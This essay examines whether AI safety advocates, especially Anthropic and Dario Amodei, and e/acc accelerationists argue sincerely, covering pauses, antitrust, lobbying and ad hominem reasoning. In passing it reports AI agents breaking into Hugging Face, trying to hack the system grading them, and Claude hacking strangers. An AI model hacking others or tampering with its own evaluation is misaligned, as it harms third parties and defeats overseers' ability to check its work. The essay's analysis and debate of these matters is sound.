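Sacks's supporters have a strong reply. Five times the value of the AI market is a strangely low value to place on the human race. If the company in the example values human survival at more than 1,180 points, or about twelve times the market, it should slow down even if its rival never does. Most people would value the survival of everyone they know well above that. Mowshowitz makes the point without arithmetic, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to carry on.

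However, the rejoinder relies on a small effect, a drop in the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent when one company slows down alone. If that company was the more careful one, slowing down could leave a careless rival in the lead. If the chance of catastrophe then rose to 21 percent, slowing down alone would be worse however highly we value human life, because it would make extinction more likely.

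Alexander's fallback plan depends on this possibility. In Buterin's summary, the careful companies race to build a lead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as a plan to dominate the world because "we are the good guys". He has also identified a serious problem for testing sincerity, since a company following the plan in good faith behaves just like a company that wants to win until the promised pause arrives.

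A proposal from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, would show sooner whether the advocates mean it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he suggests that a leading company should stop, on its own terms, training more capable models, announce the pause, and resume if nobody follows. Its staff would work on safety research and products in the meantime. The company would risk a few months of progress instead of its whole position.

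In the example, a company that values survival at 500 points gains 82.5 if its pause turns joint racing into joint slowing. If trying a pause lowers its payoff by 4 points, the trial is worth making as long as the rival is at least about 5 percent likely to join. A company that still refuses needs a reason other than competition. It might reply that a failed trial would discredit later ones, or that nobody could tell whether the rival had stopped. Irving thinks companies are bad at acting on such ambiguous evidence, but he uses this against Alexander, arguing that a promise to pause if others do is not always easier to get than a pause.

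OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work after its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, which shows that a company can stop part of its work without an agreement. Anthropic's sacrifices and its self-serving choices need to be examined in more detail than a game allows.

### The trouble with agreeing

Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate before slowing down together. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like one. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks. Sacks objected that a waiver would let the companies form a cartel, but he had himself told them to agree not to build superintelligence, which is the kind of agreement that would worry antitrust lawyers.

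On September 18, days after Sacks's challenge, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A court may find the claim weak, but it would be unfair to say that the companies invented the legal risk to get a favour.

Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for not slowing down than it seems, because a company that slows down alone, for its own reasons, has made no agreement with anyone. Altman also said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. If Congress wrote a waiver badly, it could protect ordinary price-fixing. The cleanest request would cover only talks about safety, with officials in the room and a published record. A company that insisted on more would give some support to Sacks's complaint about bargaining.

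### What people give up

Sacks's test applies only to people who have something to slow down. It can't be applied to Yoshua Bengio, who has no frontier laboratory, or to PauseAI, which has no data centers. For individuals, the nearest equivalent is a costly signal, an action that someone would lose a lot by taking if they did not hold the stated belief.

Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He did not know that OpenAI would later let him keep them. Alexander offers a different kind of evidence, that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. They could not have been hyping products they had not yet thought of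 selling. Altman, for example, published his remark about the greatest threat to humanity months before he helped found OpenAI.

All this is good evidence that the advocates' fear is real, but it doesn't show that they believe safety helps progress, which is the belief the accusers think is fake. If anything, it slightly supports the accusers, because a person who truly expects extinction has a stronger motive to want a halt and to say whatever will bring one about. To show that advocates mean what they say about growth, a defender has to find some who have made sacrifices for growth.

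### Following the money

The best candidate for this test is a funder. Johnston found that critics in the September backlash mainly advised people to follow the money, which would supposedly expose the fear of AI as a "psyop". Much of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has been one of the largest funders of AI safety for about a decade. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

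It also funds work on growth. In March 2025 it announced an Abundance and Growth Fund that would spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up scientific and technological progress and lower the cost of living, partly by making it easier to build homes and infrastructure. The money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and from others. A month earlier, the organisation had invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical AI safety research. The growth programme is therefore too large to be a token gesture. The two figures can't be used to work out how the organisation divides its budget, because the $40 million was for a single round of grants and it funds other AI work too.

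On the sincere reading, the funder believes its stated view that most technology should arrive faster and one kind needs unusual care. Its history fits this reading, since it began funding campaigns to build more housing in 2015, around the time it was taking up AI risk and long before accelerationists had a name for themselves. Matt Clancy, who leads the growth fund, had also written *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which asks whether faster science might do more harm than good. Someone who only wanted to look pro-growth would have had reason to avoid that question.

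A cynic would answer that $120 million is a small sum to a donor worth billions. The fund appeared four months after the 2024 election, when Washington had turned against AI regulation and allies who favored economic growth had become more useful. Grants for housing and science also don't show what the funder wants for AI, since a foundation could support building more homes and still want every AI laboratory shut.

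The cynic is right about the last point, but if the same people want more houses, faster drug approval and no superintelligence, then they want growth and make an exception, which is the situation-dependent view. They are not the enemies of technology that Andreessen described. The timing would matter more if their interest in growth had begun with the fund. The grants don't show what anyone else believes, however. An AI safety group doesn't show enthusiasm for growth by taking Coefficient Giving's money, and its staff may never have met the people who work on housing.

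### Signs to look for

These signs concern the claim that safety helps progress, since few people still need to test whether the advocates are afraid. They would count in favour of an advocate's sincerity:

- The advocate tells legislators and colleagues the same thing, and answers directly when someone asks which AI systems they would stop and for how long.
- They have opposed a safety rule because it would do too much damage to innovation, even though their allies supported it.
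- They welcome a safety measure that turns out to speed development up.
- They have spent money, time or reputation on growth in fields where AI safety gains nothing from it.
- If they run an AI company, they have tried a limited pause or published the terms on which they would join one.

These would count against it:

- Private messages show that they expect the measure to do nothing for progress, or that they value it mainly as a step towards a halt they deny wanting.
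- They mention growth only to audiences that would reject a halt.
- They lose interest in a safety measure once they learn that it won't slow anyone down.
- They change the condition for ending a pause whenever developers come close to meeting it, without giving a new reason.
- Their company asks for waivers and licences but turns down every precaution it could take alone, including cheap ones.

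## A worked case: Anthropic

Few companies have faced the charge as often as Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written at length about the benefits and dangers of AI. His record gives very little support to the idea that he secretly wants to stop AI, but it leaves more doubt about whether he will slow down as he says the industry must.

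### What Amodei said, and when

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei suggested that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He said he usually dwelt on the risks because they were all that stood in the way of that future. This is the survival version of "safety enables progress", and he was not asking anyone to slow down at the time.

A year later, after David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Amodei answered in a statement on American leadership in AI. He wrote that Anthropic believed AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Amodei had not asked for a halt, so he had no bold claim to retreat from. Still, this statement is probably the closest he came to retreating to a motte, since he responded to an attack by talking about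 medicine and growth.

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and might not be mature enough to use it. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI. He thought some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He asked governments for limited rules, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires.

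In June, Amodei asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared advanced models to aeroplanes and called for compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed. In the same essay, he argued that drug regulators should move faster, because approval typically takes seven to eight years and he expects AI to swamp them with new medicines. Asking for stricter rules on AI and faster approval of drugs is consistent with the situation-dependent view, although Anthropic, which sells AI to drug developers, would also profit from quicker approvals.

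In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower AI development. He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

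In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", where AI systems build their own successors. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can make AI safe.

His demands have grown steadily for two years. People who feared that modest safety laws would lead to stricter ones can fairly point to this, but it is an escalation without the initial bold claim and later retreat that define a motte-and-bailey.

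### Whether he named his condition in advance

A change of mind looks less suspicious if the person said beforehand what would cause it. In January Amodei wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on knowing enough about the danger to write useful rules. In June he added that governments might need measures tougher than tests, "perhaps relatively soon".

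In September Amodei gave two reasons for thinking the time had come. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was slight, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

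So he did name a condition in advance, and the events of the summer fit it reasonably well. But he had not said how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and the catastrophe he now considers close is his own forecast. Someone looking for an excuse to slow down or to carry on could have written the same sentence in January.

Amodei's account of 2023 is less convincing. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" then because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His own earlier work suggests that simple systems can be useful for studying alignment. The boat-racing agent he and Jack Clark wrote about in 2016 was far cruder than any chatbot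 of 2023, and Clark was still using it nine years later to explain how an AI's goals go wrong. Amodei also says that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate. That was equally true in 2023, when the pause letter asked for time to write rules.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. With Bostrom's figure for deaths, the delay inequality implies that a two-year delay would deprive people now alive of at most about 1.5 percent of what they stand to gain, so a fall in risk of a couple of percentage points would justify it. Amodei also knows the harm delay can do. Near the beginning of the essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, which is a strong argument against slowing down.

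### The race to the top

Amodei defends running an AI company despite his worries by appealing to what he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic would build AI carefully, still succeed commercially, and so push its rivals to compete on safety too. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

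There is some evidence for this besides his own word. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and by the following May both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

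But rivals can copy weaker safety commitments as easily as stronger ones. The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, which gave any rival that had made a similar promise a respectable precedent for dropping it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her view, the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do.

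Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that a company in the lead makes the whole field go faster. He says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, it gives Anthropic a permanent reason to stay ahead, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from simply wanting to win. CA23 doubts that the lead will be worth much in the end, and expects Anthropic to be able to use less than a month of it for safety research when that research matters most.

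### What Anthropic gave up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and gave nine reasons for asking. Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz (2026) set out both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Several of Calvin's complaints concerned Anthropic's size and speed. The company had its own chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. By its own estimate, Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. Calvin also objected to the February policy change and to a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both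 as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei conceded more on the other three matters, agreeing that Anthropic could have handled them better. The company had told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. It had remarked that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also circulated a draft bill that safety advocates hated.

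The biggest sacrifice on Amodei's own list was probably the delay of the Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had them in February but did not release them generally until June, after strengthening its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, according to Anthropic, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, so the lead was valuable. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same few months that it held back its best models.

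The table gives six of the decisions that defenders cite, with the cost of each and a reason for discounting it.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Why a sceptic might discount it |
|---|---|---|
| **Delayed the Mythos-class models** | Part of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate | Anthropic could presumably keep using the models and developing new ones |
| **Strict biological safeguards** | Rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude | A biological attack with Claude's help would cost far more |
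| **Support for SB 53** | Political trouble when AI regulation was unpopular | The law mostly required what Anthropic already did voluntarily |
| **No sales to companies under Chinese control** | Lost revenue | It fits Anthropic's wider campaign to keep chips and models from Chinese rivals |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders see its secrets and may publish embarrassing findings | Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement |
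| **5 percent of its shares for a public benefit fund** | About $75 billion at the offering price | It doesn't slow AI development |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before it became law, while saying it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also points out, correctly, that critics could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list, though this does little to settle the dispute. Mowshowitz, who is often hard on Anthropic, accepts that the decisions were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them.

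Anthropic also has a financial incentive not to slow down. It released a more capable flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, in early November, and began trading on the stock market on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI had scrapped its plan to go public that year in September, as Legum reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026). Sam Altman had called it "an ill-advised moment" because of everything happening with AI safety. OpenAI may have had other reasons for waiting, but Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect growth, and they will make a slowdown harder.

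According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to donate 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. They would each keep about $4 billion on average, so greed can't be ruled out, but it is hard to see why a greedy person would give away the other $16 billion. The pledge doesn't address the criticism that the founders want power.

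Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Some of that research presumably concerns safety, and the figures predate Amodei's call to slow down. If Anthropic does slow down, later filings may show it.

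### The draft that leaked

If safety advocates want more than they admit in public, their private lobbying requests are the natural place to look for evidence. On October 16, Politico published one such request, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill asked for less than Amodei had in June. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's version anyone could certify themselves as one, which invites companies to hire the cheapest and least troublesome. To block a dangerous model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might cause but, as Calvin noticed, not the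 harm of failing to block it. The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned the company's published framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out ideas that were too new, such as pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded and thought Anthropic had put its business first.

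Anthropic had a reason besides profit to fear a government with broad discretion. The previous winter it had fought the Department of War over how the military could use its models, and Amodei's June essay had already asked for protection against political favouritism. Whatever its reason, someone using talk of progress to disguise a push for a halt is unlikely to have drafted a bill that made dangerous models harder to block. The leak instead supports the accusation of self-interest, but only partly, because Hashim thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

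### Critics who want opposite things

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, wrote of Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying". But he argued that Amodei's concern, though genuine, comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also argued that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

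Karpf is most persuasive on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose fines. Without that backing, evaluators would earn either salaries that the industry ultimately funds or a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn. In the second case, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose.

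Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he called on governments to require evaluators at every leading company. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has also been willing to criticise its host. Mowshowitz notes that it questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. But the self-certified evaluators in the draft bill suggest that Karpf was right to worry about the details.

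From the other direction, Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial, calls Amodei a phony and endorses Sacks's advice to slow down without asking permission. The editorial is inconsistent too, since it first tells Amodei to stop coding and later hopes that "tech elites" will "shut up and code". It quotes Sacks as saying that after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" for AI companies to trade some raw power for reliability, which "is also just giving customers what they want". Sacks, who is best known for attacking Anthropic, is making the engineering version of the argument that "safety enables progress". If he is right, a company gives up little by being somewhat more careful, and Anthropic's caution is weaker evidence of conviction than Amodei suggests.

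Safety advocates complain that Anthropic is going too fast. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he said that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argued that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because others would do it worse must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. He describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and said that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. The evasion counts against Amodei, but it would be odd for him to conceal a danger he has described in several long essays, and he may just have been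 protecting the company two months before a share sale.

The day before that sale, critics from both sides of the debate over AI risk signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using "safety branding" to court investors, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying in its own interest. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The leaders of PauseAI signed, as did Max Tegmark, Gary Marcus and Soares. So did Guillaume Verdon, who helped found the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and Steven Pinker, who thinks predictions that AI will exterminate humanity are badly wrong.

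People who disagree this much could sign together because the text does not say what Anthropic should do instead. Tegmark presumably wants it to build less, and Verdon wants it to stop asking for rules that bind everyone else. The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not whether the company is too fast or too restrictive. The organisers also weren't entirely straightforward about their role. In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the statement.

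### Three verdicts

Amodei mostly avoids equivocation. He defines pacing and says that it excludes a halt. The word "race" is more ambiguous, but he defines a "race to the top" as showing by example that responsible practices are possible. If that definition replaces the phrase, the argument for being careful still holds. The argument for being in front needs the extra claim that a leader's example counts for more, which he makes openly while acknowledging its downsides. A hasty reader of the September essay might also think that Anthropic had promised to slow down, when it had promised to let outsiders watch. Amodei would be equivocating if he cited public support for evaluators as though it were support for limits on the speed of development.

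Amodei's main claims are also consistent: AI can bring enormous benefits, a full pause would be a mistake, and the most advanced work should go more slowly for a while. Some smaller claims do conflict. Anthropic has remarked that nobody can do safety from second place, but Amodei contradicts this in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead.

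The promises about stopping are harder to reconcile. Until February, Anthropic was committed to stopping if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. In November, Amodei wrote that the company "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The two promises don't contradict each other, but the later one is much weaker because it requires the company to be convinced of the danger, not just doubtful about safety. To prove an inconsistency, a critic would need something like an internal estimate that an extra year would hardly reduce the risk.

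The charge of insincerity could mean two opposite things. One is that Amodei secretly wants to halt AI, and the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. He has spent five years building the technology, raised $81 billion to build more, and privately asked Congress for weaker powers than he recommended in public. Only something like private messages in which he hoped that evaluators or speed limits would end AI development could make this accusation credible.

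The suspicion that Amodei does not really intend to slow down remains unresolved. Legum found no substantive sign in September that Anthropic was reining in its models, and the draft bill and the February decision also support the suspicion. The months without general access to Mythos and the decision to let evaluators in count against it. Karpf's explanation, that Amodei believes what he writes but puts the company first, fits all of this evidence without assuming that anyone is lying. That explanation would look less likely if Anthropic delayed a model because an evaluator objected, or published a slower training schedule and kept to it while a rival did not. The case for insincerity would become much stronger if Anthropic released a model over its evaluators' objections or lobbied against the speed limits that Amodei has proposed.

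## What a verdict settles, and the same test applied to accelerationists

Suppose a safety advocate has spent years telling legislators that safety helps progress. Her leaked private messages then show that she never believed it and hoped the claim would win support for a halt she publicly denied wanting. The messages would prove the charge against her, but not that safety hurts progress. If she had cited hospitals that bought scanning software only after an outside test, it would still be true that they waited for the test.

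### When a speaker's honesty matters

Philosophers call an argument from a speaker's conduct or situation a circumstantial ad hominem. According to Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), when a speaker's own actions commit them to the opposite of their conclusion, that casts doubt on whether they believe what they say, which makes their argument less plausible.

In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, because smoking is unhealthy. The child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child has a point if they only mean that the parent may be insincere. But it would be a fallacy to conclude that the parent's argument is worthless, since the parent might have good evidence linking smoking to lung disease. The parent could also say that nicotine is addictive, which would explain the inconsistency and probably make the warning more convincing.

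Walton suggests four questions for judging such an attack. Does the person really have the conflicting commitments? Can they explain the conflict? Does their argument depend on their credibility? Does the critic conclude only that the person's credibility is in doubt, or that what they said is false?

Some philosophers deny that there is any fallacy here. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, argues that people who point out an inconsistency are fairly asking the speaker to explain it, and are hardly ever trying to refute a claim. In an old example he discusses, a hunter accused of cruelty asks his critics why they eat meat. The question doesn't show that hunting is harmless, but the critics have to explain why killing for food is different. Similarly, an accelerationist can fairly ask someone who signed a pause letter why she also praises innovation, and she owes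 an answer.

Hitchcock seems right about the hunter but interprets everyone else a little too generously. When the entrepreneur Messer wrote that everyone selling the story of human extinction is "selling you something", he presumably wanted readers to disbelieve the story as well as distrust the sellers. In any case, Hitchcock and Walton agree that a speaker's inconsistency does not make their claim false.

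A speaker's character does matter when people are relying on it. According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, the textbook writers Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair accept personal attacks on appeals to expert authority, on candidates for positions of public trust and on statements that rest on someone's say-so. The advocate with the leaked messages should lose most of her influence if she testifies as an expert, applies for a job at a regulator or promises that a bill will go no further.

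### A disclosure bill with a dishonest sponsor

Suppose she wrote the first draft of a bill. It requires any company that spends more than $100 million on training a model to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. It gives no agency the power to block a model. She told a committee that the reports would win customers' trust, that ten companies had assured her they could comply cheaply, and that she wanted nothing further. In her messages, she says she wants a moratorium, calls the trust argument a nice story, and hopes the incident reports will frighten the public.

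Her support for disclosure is consistent with her wish for a moratorium. But the messages conflict with her claims that she believed the trust argument and wanted nothing further, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Critics may therefore doubt her word under Walton's questions, but they can't conclude that the bill is bad. The table shows what happens to some objections they might raise.

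| Objection to the bill | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants a moratorium, so disclosure won't build trust** | No | Her wishes have no effect on what customers think |
| **She wants a moratorium, so this bill is one** | No | The text gives nobody the power to stop a model |
| **The bill will lead to a moratorium** | Only with more evidence | Her messages show that she will try, not that she will succeed |
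| **Companies may not be able to comply cheaply** | Yes, and it is now stronger | The committee had only her word that they could |
| **"Serious incident" is vague enough for a regulator to abuse** | Yes | The wording is equally vague whoever wrote it |
| **Customers would demand outside checks without a law** | Yes | It is a claim about markets |

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, alias Beff Jezos, raised the objection about outside checks in a late 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said that third-party auditors would "naturally pop up" because customers need to know that a product is reliable. A legislator might answer that customers may not pay for checks that only protect strangers, and neither of them would need to mention the sponsor.

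The messages do weaken the trust argument in one respect. If she has studied how hospitals buy software and privately thinks disclosure won't influence them, her disbelief is an expert opinion that legislators should give some weight, whereas her wish for a moratorium is not evidence about hospitals.

A legislator who still likes the bill can write her promise into it. The bill could state that nothing in it allows an agency to delay a model, and it could expire after five years unless the legislature renews it.

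It would be a poor rule for politics to bar anyone who wants a moratorium from speaking about disclosure, as some critics might. Only people who wanted disclosure and nothing else could speak for the bill, and companies that profit from the absence of rules could not speak against it. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call this kind of objection a situationally disqualifying attack, because the critic claims that someone's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view.

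### Turning the charge on accelerationists

Accelerationists also have a modest claim that is easy to defend, which is that technology, such as anaesthetic, has made people better off. A possible bailey is the claim that no AI-specific rule is justified. Some writers in effective accelerationism (e/acc), the online movement that Verdon helped start in 2022, go further and seem not to mind whether machines replace people.

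The clearest text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon and a colleague published in July 2022. They argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then capitalism. They want to follow this "will of the universe" by speeding the process up. They write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some members, including Verdon, are "post-humanists" who think intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. On regulation, they say governments understand complex systems too poorly to steer them, and that the market should find the uses of new technology.

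One reader replied by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The comparison is unkind but fair, because people may have good reasons to resist an outcome even if physics favours it.

The founders deny that they are reckless. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement, reports that Verdon and another founder, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, have repeatedly supported efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord did not want to see "a single tweet" claiming otherwise. On the podcast, Verdon said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He favours "reliability engineering", but thinks the market will achieve it more efficiently than heavy-handed regulation.

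Fridman also asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological systems. He expects the market to tame AI much as breeding turned wolves into dogs. But in predicting this he didn't withdraw the values stated in the notes, since someone who didn't care whether humans survived could still expect them to. Verdon did speak of a responsibility to future humans, which counts in his favour, but he never said that a future without them would be a failure.

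### The three accusations again

Accelerationists equivocate if they argue that technology has made people better off, so AI needs no rules of its own. The technology that made people better off came with drug trials, boiler codes and seat belts, and people also benefited from giving up some technologies, such as leaded petrol. Spelled out, the argument becomes "technology, together with the rules societies made for it, has made people better off, so AI needs no rules of its own", and the conclusion no longer follows. An accelerationist could reply that the progress came despite the rules. That may be true of some rules, but it needs separate evidence.

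The word "civilization" is even more ambiguous. In the notes it means a vast organism made of companies, states and other groups, which could presumably keep growing after all humans had died. But a listener who hears that AI will help civilization grow will naturally assume that civilization includes people.

Verdon also contradicts himself about prediction. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes him saying that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability". On the podcast he refused to give a probability, on the grounds that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate one accurately. He can't hold both views, since "near zero" is an estimate.

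Critics complain more broadly that accelerationists demand hard evidence of danger while arguing for AI from the general course of history. Marc Andreessen objected that people who fear AI have no testable hypothesis. Verdon asks them to trace each step from the present to extinction and give its probability. His own case for acceleration is that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that grow, but he gives no probabilities for the steps from there to a good life for people.

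This apparent double standard has a reasonable defence. If most new technologies have turned out well, someone who expects the same of the next one is relying on a long record, and someone who predicts an exception should have to explain why.

Technology has mostly been good for the people who had it, but often terrible for those who faced better-equipped rivals, including many colonised peoples and most large animals. If AI systems became more capable than humans, humans might be in the second group. History also can't include an example of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The historical record accelerationists cite is therefore good evidence about ordinary products but much weaker evidence about superintelligence.

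Evidence of insincerity is harder to find. Verdon published his post-humanism openly and kept arguing for acceleration after Forbes revealed his name. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu's podcast interview from July 2026, covers both the movement's physics and the slogan "Accelerate or Die". Verdon had also said "grow or die" in his milder 2023 interview, and neither slogan specifies who should do the growing. An accuser who sees a full motte-and-bailey in the bold notes of 2022, the milder answers of 2023 and the slogan of 2026 would therefore still need a later statement in which Verdon again treated human survival as optional.

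Elon Musk's critics think they have better evidence. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the reactions. Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and Geoffrey Miller wrote that "sometimes the mask slips", which accuses Musk of hiding his aim, though not in Shackel's words. The post can be read as a wish to replace humans, but it is one sentence, and a bootloader stays on the computer after handing over control. Musk is also an odd example of an accelerationist, since he signed the 2023 pause letter and had endorsed pacing a few weeks before the post.

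### Who speaks for acceleration

Effective accelerationism looks more like a declared doctrine than AI safety does, because some of its supporters put "e/acc" beside their names online. The New Atlantis lists Andreessen and Garry Tan among the figures whose attention the movement caught. Shackel's rule lets critics hold people who use the label to what it stands for, but its meaning is unclear. Verdon admitted that his first announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", and the notes attribute post-humanism only to "parts of" the movement.

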